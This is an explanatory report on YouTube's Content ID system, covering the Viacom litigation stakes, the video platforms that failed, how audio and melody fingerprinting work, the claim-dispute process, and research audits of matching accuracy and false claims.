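No trial settled the question, but the answer did not affect the safe harbor. The Second Circuit held in 2012 that YouTube could limit access to its search tools without losing protection, since it had no duty to monitor. A platform in its position could therefore use the tools to win licenses, so the technical stage gave YouTube bargaining power. One lawyer the press consulted in 2007 saw nothing wrong with this and asked why a company should spend heavily on a solution and then give it away.

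### What the threat was worth

Viacom's bargaining position rested on statutory damages. The middle column below shows the statutory rates multiplied by the 63,497 clips in the suit. Google had announced a price of $1.65 billion for all of YouTube, and the shares it paid with were worth $1.775 billion when the deal closed.

| Award per work | One award for each clip (63,497) | One award for every 20 clips (3,175) |
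|---|---|---|
| $750, the minimum | $48 million | $2.4 million |
| $30,000, the ordinary maximum | $1.9 billion | $95 million |
| $150,000, the maximum for willful infringement | $9.5 billion | $476 million |

Losing would have cost Google between 3 percent of YouTube's price and nearly six times that price, based on the middle column's figures. Those totals are too high because damages are awarded per work, not per clip. Ten clips from one episode of *The Daily Show* count as one work. Separate episodes usually count as separate works, so the number of works depends on how the clips were spread across Viacom's programs. The right-hand column assumes, for illustration, that each work supplied 20 clips. Damages would then be less than a third of YouTube's price even at the willful rate.

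Copyright owners have tried to get around this limit by asking for a separate award for every user who copied a work. In 2011, a federal judge in New York rejected that approach in the record labels' case against the file-sharing service LimeWire because it would have produced absurd totals. Viacom had narrowed its claim against YouTube by asking for judgment only on the period before May 2008, which left out some 15,000 clips by YouTube's count.

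The figures also overstate Google's expected cost because Viacom might have lost, as it did twice in the trial court. If Google's lawyers had put Viacom's chance of winning at one in four, a $476 million award would have had an expected cost of $119 million.

High awards were still possible. The Cox jury awarded almost $100,000 per work, though the award did not survive the appeal. Viacom also began with bigger numbers, alleging more than 160,000 unauthorized clips in its complaint (JURIST, 2007). At the willful rate, with one award per clip, damages would come to $24 billion. No court was likely to award that much, but a board of directors could not simply ignore the risk.

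Google's offer is a better guide to what the parties thought was at stake. During the talks that ended in February 2007, Google proposed a license package that it valued at at least $590 million, more than a third of what it had paid for YouTube. Viacom wanted compensation for past infringement as part of any deal, so some of this money would have settled those claims. But if the 20-clip assumption is roughly right, the offer exceeded the most that Viacom could have won on those clips, and Google must have been offering to pay largely for the future use of popular shows.

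Viacom's refusal also tested how much YouTube still needed those shows. YouTube's views kept rising after Viacom's mass takedown that February, according to Chad Hurley. The site was already growing fast and might have grown faster with the clips, but no single owner could now stop it by withdrawing its videos. In 2005, when by Chen's estimate most views depended on infringing videos, a joint refusal by the big media companies might have killed the site.

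### The platforms that failed

YouTube is the best-known case because it survived, and judging the strategy by its survivors makes it look safer than it was.

Veoh, a smaller video site, went bankrupt despite winning in court. Universal Music sued it in September 2007 without first sending a takedown notice, less than a year after licensing YouTube. Veoh signed the October principles the following month, but Universal had not, so it was not bound by them. In September 2009 a federal judge in California ruled that the safe harbor protected Veoh. Five months later the company filed for bankruptcy, and its chief executive blamed the cost of the litigation. The Ninth Circuit upheld the ruling in December 2011, when little of the business remained, but refused to make Universal pay Veoh's legal fees.

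Universal had also tried to sue three of Veoh's investors. The courts rejected those claims, but such a suit hurts a small company seeking funding long before a judge dismisses it. YouTube's founders and investors had sold the company to Google four months before Viacom sued, and Google had about $11 billion in cash at the end of 2006.

Grooveshark, a music streaming service that began in 2006, let its users upload songs and relied on the same safe harbor. It obtained a license from EMI, one of the four major labels, but lost it. In 2014 a federal judge in New York found that Grooveshark's own officers and employees had uploaded thousands of recordings to fill out the catalog, so the copying was not simply its users' doing. Facing possible damages of about $736 million, Grooveshark settled with the labels in April 2015, apologized, shut down and handed over its website.

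Megaupload, a file storage service run by Kim Dotcom, never reached the point of negotiating licenses. In January 2012 US prosecutors charged Dotcom and his colleagues with criminal copyright infringement and seized the company's domain names, and New Zealand police arrested him. The prosecutors alleged that Megaupload had paid people to upload popular files and that, when a copyright owner reported a link, it had disabled only that link and left the file available through others. Dotcom denied the charges. Two of his colleagues later pleaded guilty in New Zealand. A criminal case leaves a company much less room to bargain, because copyright owners can't settle it by selling a license.

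These cases can't be used to calculate a success rate, because nobody has a full list of the sites that tried the same thing. They do suggest that YouTube, unlike the others, had a rich buyer before the largest lawsuit was filed and a staff that had mostly left the uploading to users.

Caution did not guarantee success either. Google Video's reviewers blocked about 10 percent of uploads, nine-tenths of them over copyright. As YouTube pulled ahead in 2006, Google's executives debated whether to relax those rules. Eun wrote that they should beat YouTube, "but not at all costs". YouTube was also easier to use and to embed in other websites, so its looser copyright policy was only part of its advantage. Google ended the reviews around the time it bought YouTube, and in 2009 it stopped accepting uploads to Google Video.

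## How content matching works

YouTube did not join the 2007 principles and has set the rules of its own system ever since. Rights holders that YouTube has approved decide in advance what should happen to any video containing their work. Software applies that decision to each matching upload, usually without anyone watching the video.

### From reference file to claim

A rights holder starts by creating what YouTube calls an asset, a record of one piece of intellectual property. Suppose a label registers Aretha Franklin's recording of "Rolling in the Deep". It enters the title, the artist and the label, lists the countries where it owns the recording, and supplies the recording itself as a reference file. One asset can hold several reference files, which the public cannot play. According to YouTube's *What is a reference?*, a film might have one in widescreen and another in the older 4:3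 format.

The song's publisher registers the composition separately, and also does so through sound. According to *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement* (Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues, 2026), a study that tested Content ID with the researchers' own uploads, the publisher identifies a recording of the song and declares that it owns the underlying composition.

YouTube's *Content eligible for Content ID* limits references to material for which the rights holder has exclusive rights in the countries it names. This rules out public-domain works, freely licensed works and clips used under fair use. Karaoke tracks, sound-alike recordings and stock sound effects are also ineligible because they are too hard to tell apart from other people's material. If a late-night talk show delivers an episode that includes a clip from a guest's new film, it should exclude the clip from the reference.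 Otherwise, the software may claim the filmmaker's own upload of that film.

Once a video matches, the label's policy determines what happens to it. The label can monetize the video, which means ads run on it and the label collects the revenue, sometimes sharing it with the uploader. It can also block the video, or leave it up and track how many people watch. Policies can depend on the length of the match and on whether the sound, the picture or both matched, according to YouTube's *Best practices for references*. A film studio could block any upload with more than ten minutes of its film, track shorter clips, and send matches of the soundtrack alone to an employee for review. Policies can also differ by country, so the same wedding video may carry ads in France and be unavailable in Japan.

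YouTube's software computes a fingerprint of each reference file's sound or images and compares uploads with it. When it finds a match, it places a claim on the video and applies the rights holder's policy. Uploaders can see a likely claim before they publish, so they can cut the matching material first. Rights holders can also claim videos by hand when the software misses them, but YouTube reported that fewer than 0.5 percent of claims in the second half of 2023 were made this way.

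### How software recognizes a recording

The best-known method of audio fingerprinting comes from Shazam, a service that names a song from a few seconds of sound picked up by a phone. *An Industrial-Strength Audio Search Algorithm* (Wang, 2003) describes the method. Content ID may differ in its details, but Shazam's method shows how a program can identify a recording despite the noise of a party.

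The program first converts the recording into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each frequency and moment. It keeps only the peaks, the points with more energy than everything around them, and discards their loudness. Many peaks stay at the same frequency and moment even if someone turns up the bass or talks over the song.

Millions of songs have a peak near 440 hertz, so a single peak does little to identify a song. The program therefore pairs each peak with several that follow shortly after it, and stores the two frequencies and the time between them for each pair. If each of these three numbers can take about a thousand values, a pair has about a billion possible forms. Wang estimated that using pairs made searching about 10,000 times faster but required about ten times the storage.

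The final step is to check the timing. Suppose a guest films a wedding dance to Franklin's recording and uploads the video. The table uses invented numbers to show four pairs that occur in both the video and the reference file.

| Pair of peaks and the gap between them | Time in the video | Time in the reference | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 440 Hz, 660 Hz, 0.4 s | 9.0 s | 61.0 s | 52.0 s |
| 520 Hz, 780 Hz, 0.5 s | 10.1 s | 62.1 s | 52.0 s |
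| 300 Hz, 410 Hz, 0.2 s | 10.7 s | 17.9 s | 7.2 s |
| 350 Hz, 590 Hz, 0.3 s | 11.5 s | 63.5 s | 52.0 s |

Three of the pairs have the same difference, 52 seconds, which is what we would see if the guest had started filming 52 seconds into the song. The pair with a difference of 7.2 seconds is a coincidence, perhaps produced by someone's voice. The program's score is the number of pairs that share a difference. A real comparison would use far more pairs, and an unrelated song would produce scattered differences and a low score.

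Noise destroys some peaks, and a pair survives only if both of its peaks do. If half the peaks survive, only a quarter of the pairs will. The program compensates by joining each peak to about ten others. The chance that a peak survives along with at least one of its ten partners is then 0.5 × (1 − 0.5¹⁰), or 49.95 percent, almost the same as the 50 percent chance that the peak itself survives. Wang reported that a badly corrupted 15-second sample could produce a match when only 1 or 2 percent of its pairs survived. In a test with noise recorded in a pub, the program identified the right song about half the time when the noise had roughly eight times the power of the music.

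The designers of a matching system choose how high a score must be to count as a match. Shazam's engineers looked at the scores of wrong songs, chose an acceptable rate of false matches, such as one in 1,000 or one in 10,000, and set the threshold to meet it. A lower threshold would catch more damaged copies but also produce more false matches.

This method identifies one particular recording. The program could tell apart two performances by the same artist that sounded identical to a listener. Wang did not expect it to work on concert performances, because a band never repeats its timing to the millisecond. But he found several artists whose concerts matched their records, and thought lip-synching was the most plausible explanation.

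Uploaders who want to avoid a claim exploit this precision. Raising the pitch of a song moves every frequency, and speeding it up shortens every gap, so the pairs no longer match the stored ones unless the software allows for such changes. Uploaders also mirror the picture in a video, put a frame around it or change its colors. YouTube keeps adapting its software to these tricks, but it cannot loosen the matching so much that it catches works that are merely similar.

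### How software recognizes a tune

When a woman films herself singing "Rolling in the Deep" at a piano, the peaks will not line up with those of Franklin's recording, and only the pattern of notes will match. A tune that goes C, E, G rises by four semitones and then by three. Sung a little higher, as D, F sharp, A, it rises by the same steps.

*The Intervalgram*, by three Google researchers, Walters, Ross and Lyon, describes a fingerprint designed around those steps. Their program estimates the pitch of the music 50 times a second and ignores which octave it is in. For each window of about 26 seconds, it records how far the notes are in pitch from a prominent pitch at the center, so the key of the performance no longer matters. Notes close in time to the center get short time slots and notes further away get longer ones, which makes the fingerprint less sensitive to tempo. The program then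 lines up the fingerprints of two performances, allowing one to run somewhat ahead of the other.

They tested this on 80 pairs of recordings, each pair being two versions of one song. Given one version, the program ranked the other first in 43 cases, or 54 percent. This result is far weaker than those for recording search, partly because finding covers is harder. They also wanted a system that could run without human checks, so they cared more about avoiding false matches than about finding every cover. The work is more than a decade old and does not show how many covers Content ID finds today.

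Content ID looks for a matching recording first and for a matching melody only if it finds no recording, according to a Google patent that Arnórsson and colleagues describe. One video can still receive several claims, for example one from Sony for the recording and one from the publisher Warner Chappell for the composition. A publisher can also link its composition to a label's recording, and may then earn royalties even when the software matches only the recording.

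### A match, a hash, a classifier and a judgment

Content matching differs from two other automatic checks, exact file hashes and classifiers. An exact file hash is a short code computed from every byte of a file. It finds perfect copies with little computation, but saving a film at a lower resolution changes the bytes and produces an unrelated code. A classifier is software that has learned from examples to recognize a kind of content, such as nudity or gunfire. It needs no reference file, but it cannot identify whose film it is. YouTube now needs to classify music too. Diab (2026), in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*, announced that YouTube excludes fully AI-generated tracks from subscription payouts, and those tracks can't be identified from a list of known recordings.

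None of these checks is enough for a legal finding of infringement. A court has to establish who owns the work, whether the uploader copied protected parts of it, and whether a license or a defense such as fair use excuses the copying.

| Upload | Exact file hash | Content matching | Classifier | Court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pirated film, saved in a new format | No match | Matches the studio's file | Could recognize a feature film | Infringement, unless licensed |
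| A home performance of a pop song | No match | Can match the tune, not the recording | Could recognize singing | Needs the publisher's permission, unless a defense applies |
| A parody that keeps the original tune | No match | Can match the tune | Might recognize comedy | May be fair use |
| A pianist's own recording of a Beethoven sonata | No match | Should find nothing, but can go wrong | Could recognize piano music | Lawful |

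The film is the easiest case, but even there a correct match does not establish infringement. YouTube describes a producer who asked it to remove a film that matched perfectly but did not infringe, because the producer's own distributor had licensed it to the site.

Better matching cannot solve the problem the parody raises. It makes the software more likely to find the original tune under new words, and a parody depends on that resemblance. Whether the new words comment on the original, and whether the parody harms the original's market, are questions about meaning and economics, which matching does not assess. A studio can set its policy to ignore short matches or send them to an employee, but length is a poor guide, because a pirated clip may show only the winning goal of a game, while a parody may need a whole song.

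Matching fails on the sonata for a different reason. Beethoven's music is out of copyright, but a label's recent recording of it is not. If the pianist uploads that recording, the label's claim is valid. If she uploads her own playing, the recording search should find nothing, but a melody search could match her performance to someone else's because it is built to ignore differences between performers. YouTube forbids public-domain compositions as references, which ought to prevent this. But Arnórsson and colleagues note that YouTube does not ask rights holders when their copyrights expire. The software keeps making claims until the owner remembers to update the entry or somebody objects.

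### Disputing a claim

The music critic talked over a minute of Franklin's recording in her review. The label's policy is to monetize, so the review stays up and its ads now earn money for the label. She believes this is fair use and files a dispute. It goes to the label, which has 30 days to respond.

When an uploader disputes a Content ID claim, the claimant judges the dispute. YouTube's *Dispute a Content ID claim* explains that the company does not judge disputes itself because it does not know who has licensed what and cannot determine what counts as fair use. Judge Stanton gave much the same reason in the Viacom case for not expecting hosts to recognize infringement on sight.

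If the label releases the claim or does nothing for 30 days, the claim comes off the video. If the label reinstates the claim, the critic can appeal, and the label then has seven days to respond, down from 30 before September 2022. It must release the claim, let it expire, or file a formal copyright removal request, which moves the dispute from YouTube's private system to the takedown procedure of section 512.

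The critic now risks losing more than advertising money. A valid removal request takes the review down and puts a copyright strike on her channel, and YouTube can terminate a channel that collects three. The label can schedule the removal seven days ahead, which gives her time to avoid the strike by withdrawing the appeal and accepting the claim. If she doesn't withdraw, she can send a counter-notice, and the label then has 10 business days to show that it has taken legal action. If the label uses all its time, the whole sequence takes about seven weeks, not counting the time she spends on her own replies.

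An uploader whose video is blocked can skip the first stage and go straight to an appeal, because a blocked video loses viewers every day. This shortens the wait to about three weeks if the dispute goes through all the remaining stages.

Under YouTube's *Monetization during Content ID disputes*, she has five days to dispute the claim if she wants YouTube to hold all the advertising money the video earns from the date of the claim. If the label claims the video on March 1 and she disputes the claim on March 4, YouTube holds everything earned since March 1 and later pays it to whoever wins. If she waits until March 20, YouTube holds only what the video earns from that day on, and the label keeps the earlier money. Many videos attract most of their viewers in the first days, so a critic who takes two weeks to get legal advice may win the dispute but recover very little. Until 2016 the rules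 were worse for her, because a disputed video earned nothing for anyone.

Very few claims get far in the dispute process. YouTube counted 1,016,137,305 claims in the second half of 2023. Uploaders disputed about 4.2 million of them and filed 179,008 appeals. After failed appeals, rights holders had 13,486 videos removed, and the uploaders sent 2,996 counter-notices. Fewer than 1 percent of these, or fewer than 30, led to a lawsuit or a case before a similar tribunal.

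### When payment replaced blocking

In 2025 rights holders made 2,502,941,368 Content ID claims, 14 percent more than in 2024, according to the YouTube transparency report summarized in TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. The number of claims differs from the number of infringements because one video can receive several claims and some claimed videos are lawful. Rights holders chose to monetize more than 90 percent of the claims.

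Content ID's total advertising payments to rights holders passed $1 billion in 2014 and $3 billion in 2018, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Has Paid Out More Than $3 Billion To Copyright Holders* (2018). The total was more than $9 billion in December 2022 and more than $12 billion in December 2024, which implies about $1.5 billion a year between those dates. That is roughly 70 cents for each of the 2.2 billion claims made in 2024, though some of the money came from videos claimed in earlier years. At that rate, Content ID's advertising payments would be about 6 percent of the more than $70 billion that YouTube paid creators, artists and media companies over the three years to January 2024.

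The platform also benefits from monetization. Grosse Ruse-Khan (2020), in *Automated Copyright Enforcement Online*, put YouTube's share of the advertising revenue from claimed videos at around 40 to 50 percent, based on earlier research. If that split held throughout, YouTube has kept between $8 billion and $12 billion. By 2018 it had spent about $100 million building and staffing the system. A blocked video earns the company nothing, so it had a strong reason to make monetization the easy choice for rightsholders.

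Payment largely ended the disagreement between rights holders' lawyers and marketers that Tim Wu described in 2007. A studio no longer has to choose between removing a fan's video and giving up control over it, since it can leave the video up, collect the revenue and block it later. As with the compulsory licenses that ended earlier waves of mass copying, users can post without asking first and the owner gets paid, but here owners can refuse and private contracts set the price.

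Uploaders had more mixed results. The wedding guest benefits, because she never expected to earn anything from her video and can use a song that would have been hard to license. The critic does worse, because the label can take all the revenue from her video even though she made most of what people came to see. If her use is fair, the label had no right to payment. Grosse Ruse-Khan objects that debate about filters has concentrated on blocking, while monetization, which is far more common, lets platforms and rights holders profit from users' work without anyone asking whether copyright law entitles them to. Monetization is also easier to overlook than removal, and a creator whose video stays up may decide that disputing the lost income isn't worth risking a strike.

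### Beyond what section 512 requires

Section 512 lets a host wait for a notice about each copy, whereas Content ID checks uploads before anyone complains, and one reference file covers every later copy. Content ID also lets a rights holder earn money from an infringing video through the host, which the statute does not provide for. US law does not require platforms to do any of this. Grosse Ruse-Khan suggests that they accept the legal risk of monitoring mainly for the revenue, but also to avoid lawsuits, look trustworthy to rights holders and get ahead of stricter laws.

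The private system gives uploaders less protection than the statute does. An automatic claim doesn't include the good-faith statement required in a takedown notice, because nobody has looked at the particular video. An uploader can file a statutory counter-notice only after a dispute, an appeal and a removal request, and by then her channel has a strike.

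## How accurate content matching is

YouTube's managers call Content ID accurate and its critics call it inaccurate, but they often mean different things by the word. Four kinds of accuracy matter here. The software may name the wrong song. It may claim a performance that nobody is entitled to claim, such as the pianist's own recording of Beethoven. It may miss a video that contains the label's recording of Aretha Franklin. It may also correctly find that recording in the critic's review, where fair use may well cover it.

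Researchers can test the first three kinds by uploading music whose legal status they already know. Arnórsson and colleagues did this with thousands of videos.

| Kind of accuracy | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the right work | Claims on commercial recordings that named the right song | 97.9% of 2,186 claims |
| Claiming only what is protected | Free-to-use classical recordings that drew no claim | 54.6% of 790 recordings |
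| Catching what is protected | Commercial recordings that drew a claim | 54.7% of 4,000 recordings |
| Respecting lawful uses | Nothing, because they did not test fair use | Unknown |

The first row shows matching accuracy. The next two rows together show enforcement accuracy, which is much lower. All these figures may change before publication. They come from a July 2026 draft that the researchers marked as not for citation.

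### How the researchers tested Content ID

The team made 15,740 videos, each with a piece of music over a blank screen, and uploaded them privately. They read the data that YouTube sends to an uploader's browser, which showed who had made each claim, whether it was for a recording or a composition, and in which countries it applied. The data also showed when Content ID had finished scanning a video, so they did not mistake a slow scan for a missing claim.

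The researchers used three sets of music. The first contained 4,000 clips of copyrighted commercial recordings, each 30 seconds long. They drew the clips from 907,473 Spotify tracks in more than 6,000 genres and made sure to include obscure songs as well as hits.

The second set contained 790 recordings of classical pieces whose copyright had expired. The performers or publishers had released these recordings under Creative Commons licenses, which let anyone reuse them on certain conditions. Almost half came from concerts at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum in Boston. YouTube's rules exclude such recordings from Content ID, so every claim on them was a mistake.

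The third set covered 630 compositions by 22 early twentieth-century composers. All were still under copyright in the European Union, but some had entered the public domain in the United States. For example, Shostakovich's First Symphony, published in 1927, is free to use there, but his Fifth, published in 1939, is not.

### Naming the right work

Content ID claimed 2,186 of the 4,000 commercial clips and named the right song in 2,141 of those claims. The researchers checked this by comparing the title and artist on each claim with Spotify's entry, using a language model to settle cases where the wording differed. They could not listen to the reference files, so some of the 45 apparent mistakes may be correct matches to mislabeled files, and some apparent successes may be matches to a different recording of the same song.

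The 790 classical recordings received 417 claims. Of these, 386 (92.6 percent) had the right composition, but none had the right recording. For example, Content ID might identify a 1960s performance of a Bach suite as a 2010 recording by another artist.

Arnórsson and colleagues conclude that the matching technology works well and that most errors come from incomplete or unreliable rights data and from the rules on who may use the system. That conclusion fits the commercial recordings but seems too generous for the classical ones. Of the 417 claims on the classical recordings, 295 were for rights in a recording. If the pianist uploads her own playing and the software identifies it as a label's recording, the software has confused two performances, even though the label's rights may be valid and its data correct. A recording search like Shazam's should be able to tell the two apart. It is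 also possible that somebody registered the museum's own recordings under a different name, which the researchers could not rule out without hearing the reference files. Better data on copyright terms would not fix either problem.

### What goes unclaimed

Content ID made no claim on 1,814 of the 4,000 commercial clips, or 45.4 percent. To estimate how many of these clips the software may have failed to recognize, the researchers used a 2007 study in which two Google engineers tested similar technology. When that software had a reference for a recording, it recognized 90 percent of short, degraded clips and 99.7 percent of full tracks.

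Of the clips, 54.65 percent drew a claim, and 97.9 percent of claims were correct, so 53.5 percent of clips drew a correct claim. Depending on whether the software could recognize 99.7 or 90 percent of the clips, between 53.7 and 59.5 percent of the recognizable ones drew a correct claim. Even at the lower recognition rate, then, about 40 percent of the recognizable clips got no correct claim. Most of the gap must have another cause, such as a recording that nobody had added to the database or an owner who chose not to enforce.

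Content ID claimed about 90 percent of the recordings from Universal, Sony and Warner but only 51 percent of those from independent labels. After adjustment for the country where each recording was registered, the figures are about 94 and 57 percent. Popularity mattered mostly for the independents. Between the least and the most popular tracks, the chance of a claim rose by 67 percentage points for independent recordings and by 25 for major-label ones. The major labels appear to register nearly everything they own, while smaller labels' protection depends on how popular a song is.

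In 2025 YouTube had approved only 7,626 rights holders for direct access to Content ID, and 4,454 of them used it. A musician who releases her own songs can reach Content ID through a distributor or a rights-management firm, usually for a fee or a share of the revenue. For a song with few listeners, this may cost more than it earns.

An unclaimed copy is therefore not always an error. The musician may have tried and failed to get into Content ID, or she may be happy for fans to use her song, like many owners in Wu's account of tolerated use. The researchers could not tell what owners intended, so the 45.4 percent measures how much protected music went unclaimed, not how many owners wanted a remedy and couldn't get one.

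Their test also leaves out film and television and uses unaltered clips, whereas people who want to avoid a claim change the pitch or mirror the picture. TechSpot's *YouTube hosts thousands of pirated films and TV shows* described unauthorized uploads from July 2024 to May 2025 that together drew more than 250 million views. They included Disney's new *Lilo & Stitch*, which over 200,000 people had already watched on YouTube. A YouTube spokesman answered that Content ID had flagged 2.2 billion videos in a year, but nobody can work out from that figure how much the system misses. The small number of claims that rights holders make by hand doesn't show this either, because they can only claim the copies they have found.

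### Claims on music that anyone may use

Content ID wrongly claimed 359 of the 790 free classical recordings, an error rate that was, by coincidence, also 45.4 percent. Nearly all the claimants chose to monetize the recordings, so a museum or pianist who gave a performance away could find ads on it that earned money for someone else.

YouTube largely trusts what rights holders tell it about which compositions they own. One claimant, LatinAutorPerf, appeared in 81 of the 417 classical claims, twice as many as any other. Some of its claims and those of affiliated accounts named the wrong composer. One attributed a piece by Joseph Haydn, who died more than 200 years ago, to Béla Bartók, some of whose music is still under copyright. Arnórsson and colleagues consider the pattern consistent with copyfraud, the false assertion of copyright over work that is free to use. But they did not observe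 the reasons behind the claims or their labels, and careless data entry could produce similar mistakes.

The Shostakovich test shows that rights data can be wrong even when the claimant is the real owner. A publisher should claim Shostakovich's First Symphony in Europe but not in the United States. Of 641 claims on compositions that were free to use in the US, 315 (49 percent) applied there anyway, compared with 62 percent of claims on compositions still protected there. Among works by the same composer, the difference was only six to nine percentage points. Publishers seem to set the countries once for a composer's whole catalog instead of checking each piece.

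The US copyright status of an old composition is hard to determine because it can depend on where and when the score was first published and whether the copyright was renewed. The researchers estimated it in three ways, using publication dates, the copyright notes in an online score library, and a language model with web search. All three gave similar results, but none is as reliable as a lawyer's opinion on each work.

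Classical music is probably close to the worst case for Content ID, since many performers record the same notes and many of the rights have expired, so the 45 percent is not a fair estimate for home videos in general. Content ID also makes false matches on other material that nobody can own. According to a paper on Content ID and fair use by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, a ten-hour video of white noise drew one claim on less than a second of sound and five other false matches. YouTube describes a case in which a news channel included public-domain NASA footage of a Mars rover in a reference file. Content ID then claimed other channels' videos with the same footage, including NASA's own.

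YouTube has a team that looks for such reference files. It asks the owner to cut the offending segment, withdraw the file or request another review. If the owner doesn't answer, YouTube removes the file and releases every claim that came from it. This works well when a file produces a burst of suspicious claims, but less well when a false entry produces only a few claims on obscure sonatas.

### Reading the dispute rate

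YouTube's own figures look far better. TorrentFreak reported that uploaders disputed 12,840,608 Content ID claims in 2025, or 0.51 percent of the 2.5 billion total, and won 67 percent of those disputes. Rights holders therefore withdrew or let lapse about 8.7 million claims, or 0.35 percent of the total, not counting any that uploaders overturned on appeal.

The 0.35 percent and 45 percent figures differ partly because they are shares of different totals. Arnórsson and colleagues measured how many free recordings drew a claim. The share of all claims that are wrong also depends on how common such recordings are. Suppose that 1,000 of every 100,000 music uploads are classical recordings like those in the test and the rest are commercial tracks. At the rates they found, Content ID would claim 454 of the classical recordings and about 54,100 of the commercial tracks. Only 0.8 percent of its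 claims would be wrong, even though it had claimed nearly half of the classical recordings, which it should have left alone. If classical recordings made up a tenth of uploads, 8.5 percent of claims would be wrong. Nobody outside YouTube knows the real mix.

The rest of the gap comes from how people interpret disputes. YouTube treats the low dispute rate as a sign that its system works well. Its announcement of its first copyright transparency report, *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* (2021), pointed to "low levels of disputes", particularly for automatic tools. In later reports, YouTube added that the process gives uploaders "real recourse" when they dispute a claim. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *YouTube's first Copyright Transparency Report 2021* (2022) went further and used the dispute figures to estimate how many claims were unjustified. Paul Keller reached the opposite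 conclusion about the same report, in a post whose title ended *Overblocking is real*.

The 0.35 percent would be the error rate only if uploaders disputed every wrong claim and won only when they were right, and neither is true. YouTube counts a dispute as won when the claimant releases the claim or doesn't respond for 30 days, so a valid claim can lapse because nobody at a small distributor answered an email. Claimants seem to let claims lapse often. *Algorithmic (In)Tolerance* (Berkowitz, 2023) tested how social media platforms handled Beethoven's music. Arnórsson and colleagues report that claimants released eight of the 29 disputed claims in that study and let the other 21 expire.

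This means the 0.35 percent isn't a strict minimum. The more serious doubt is about the 99.49 percent of claims that nobody disputed. Many must be correct, since a wedding guest who uploads a video with a pop song in it has no reason to dispute the claim. But the statistics also count a wrong claim as undisputed when the creator decides it isn't worth fighting.

YouTube also points out that uploaders dispute manual claims more than twice as often as automated ones. In the second half of 2023, the rates were 0.97 and 0.42 percent. The company attributes this to years of tuning its software. But the two groups of videos differ, because rights holders make manual claims on videos that the software missed. YouTube says these often contain only a brief excerpt of the work, and uploaders are most likely to believe they have a fair use defense when the excerpt is brief.

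The outcomes of rejected disputes are more informative. A claimant can reinstate a disputed claim at little risk, but if the uploader appeals, the claimant must drop the claim or send a formal removal request. In 2025, 75 percent of appeals ended in the uploader's favor. Uploaders who appeal probably have better cases than those who don't, so we can't assume that three-quarters of all rejected disputes were sound. Still, many claimants were willing to insist on a claim only when doing so carried little risk.

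### Why creators give in

In the second half of 2023, uploaders lost about 1.4 million disputes and appealed only 6 percent of them. When an appeal failed, the uploader canceled it or deleted the video in 84 percent of cases.

EFF had offered an explanation in its reply to YouTube's first transparency report. Creators told the group they feared copyright strikes, and eventually losing their channels, if they challenged a claim. Most people who make videos for a living can't find as large an audience elsewhere. One music reviewer accepted every claim and gave up most or all of the direct income from the videos, because fighting them would have taken months.

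According to YouTube's figures, only about one in 300 of the disputes and direct appeals of late 2023 ended in the removal of a video, so this fear seems larger than the average risk. But some cases end much worse than average, and a creator cannot easily tell beforehand whether hers will. The same rights holder may also have claims on dozens of her videos, and can request the removal of any of them at any time. Someone who pays rent from the channel's income may reasonably give up a few hundred dollars to avoid a small chance of losing that income.

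EFF campaigns against mandatory filters, and its evidence is mainly interviews and complaints. This evidence shows convincingly why some creators don't dispute claims, but not how many wrong claims go unchallenged as a result.

Some creators make videos that publicly contest claims and criticize YouTube's system. *Copyright callouts and the promise of creator-driven platform governance* (Hallinan, Reynolds and Rothenstein, 2024) studies these callouts and describes them as one of the main ways creators push back. They work best for people who already have an audience, and a channel with 40 subscribers gains little from them.

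YouTube has meanwhile made it easier to give in to a claim. Since November 2026, creators outside the European Economic Area can clear a claim by replacing the song with one of four AI-generated instrumentals, according to *YouTube gives creators 4 AI tracks to clear music copyright claims* (Rijo, 2026). The swap is convenient for a traveler who had a pop song playing in the background, but it would remove the song the music critic was reviewing. Each swap also settles a claim without a dispute, whether or not the claim was valid.

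### Lawful uses that still match

Even perfect matching cannot determine whether a use is fair. Arnórsson and colleagues deliberately left fair use out of their test. To include it, they would have needed thousands of videos whose fair use status was certain, and usually only a court can settle that.

In the best-known example, from January 2020, NYU School of Law posted a recording of a panel on how experts compare songs in copyright cases. The speakers included experts from both sides of the lawsuit over whether Robin Thicke's "Blurred Lines" copied Marvin Gaye's music, and they played parts of the songs. Content ID claimed the video. Even the law school's specialists, who were sure that they had not infringed, couldn't work out whether the school would lose its channel if a challenge failed. According to EFF's paper, they held off on a challenge while they waited for an answer, which never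 came. The claims eventually disappeared without explanation.

Most of the effect on lawful speech probably occurs before anyone makes a claim. The creators EFF interviewed use the shortest excerpt rather than the one that best makes their point, and they re-edit videos until the software finds no match. EFF says that music criticism that plays the songs it discusses is rare on YouTube, and that classical musicians worry about posting public-domain works. One creator with more than a million subscribers said that on YouTube "the only thing that matters is are you smarter than a robot." None of YouTube's figures include videos that people edited to pass the filter or never made.

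A license doesn't prevent a claim either. The software compares sound and pictures and has no record of private agreements, so a filmmaker who has paid to use a song can still lose the advertising money to the label until she objects. *Great Disappearance Acts* (2026) also argues that there are probably more false positives than disputes suggest, because filters cannot yet meaningfully account for copyright exceptions.

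The formal notice procedure gives fair use a little more protection. In *Lenz v. Universal*, the Ninth Circuit held that a rights holder must consider fair use before sending a takedown notice. It also held that a sincere belief that the use is not fair is enough, even if unreasonable, so careless senders risk little. The duty does not cover automatic Content ID claims, which are not takedown notices. YouTube's staff sometimes reject removal requests because a copyright exception applies, as they did with 0.42 percent of those sent through the public web form in the second half of 2023. YouTube gives the example of a company that tried to remove a video criticizing it because the video used the company's commercial.

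*Internet Safe Harbors and the Transformation of Copyright Law* (2017) notes that automated enforcement may make platforms more hospitable to some kinds of user content, but warns that it may also burden fair use. In the audit, rights holders blocked only 5 percent of the commercial clips they claimed. If they treat parodies the same way, most claimed parodies will stay online, but their creators will usually lose the income from them.

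Researchers studying real uploads have had to rely on removals, because outsiders can see that a video is gone but not who collects its advertising money. In *This Video is Unavailable*, Erickson and Kretschmer followed 1,839 music parodies from January 2012 and found that about a third had been taken down within roughly four years. The figure is worrying because parody is often lawful, but some of these videos may have infringed. They also found it hard to tell whether a rights holder had chosen to remove a video or an automatic system had blocked it.

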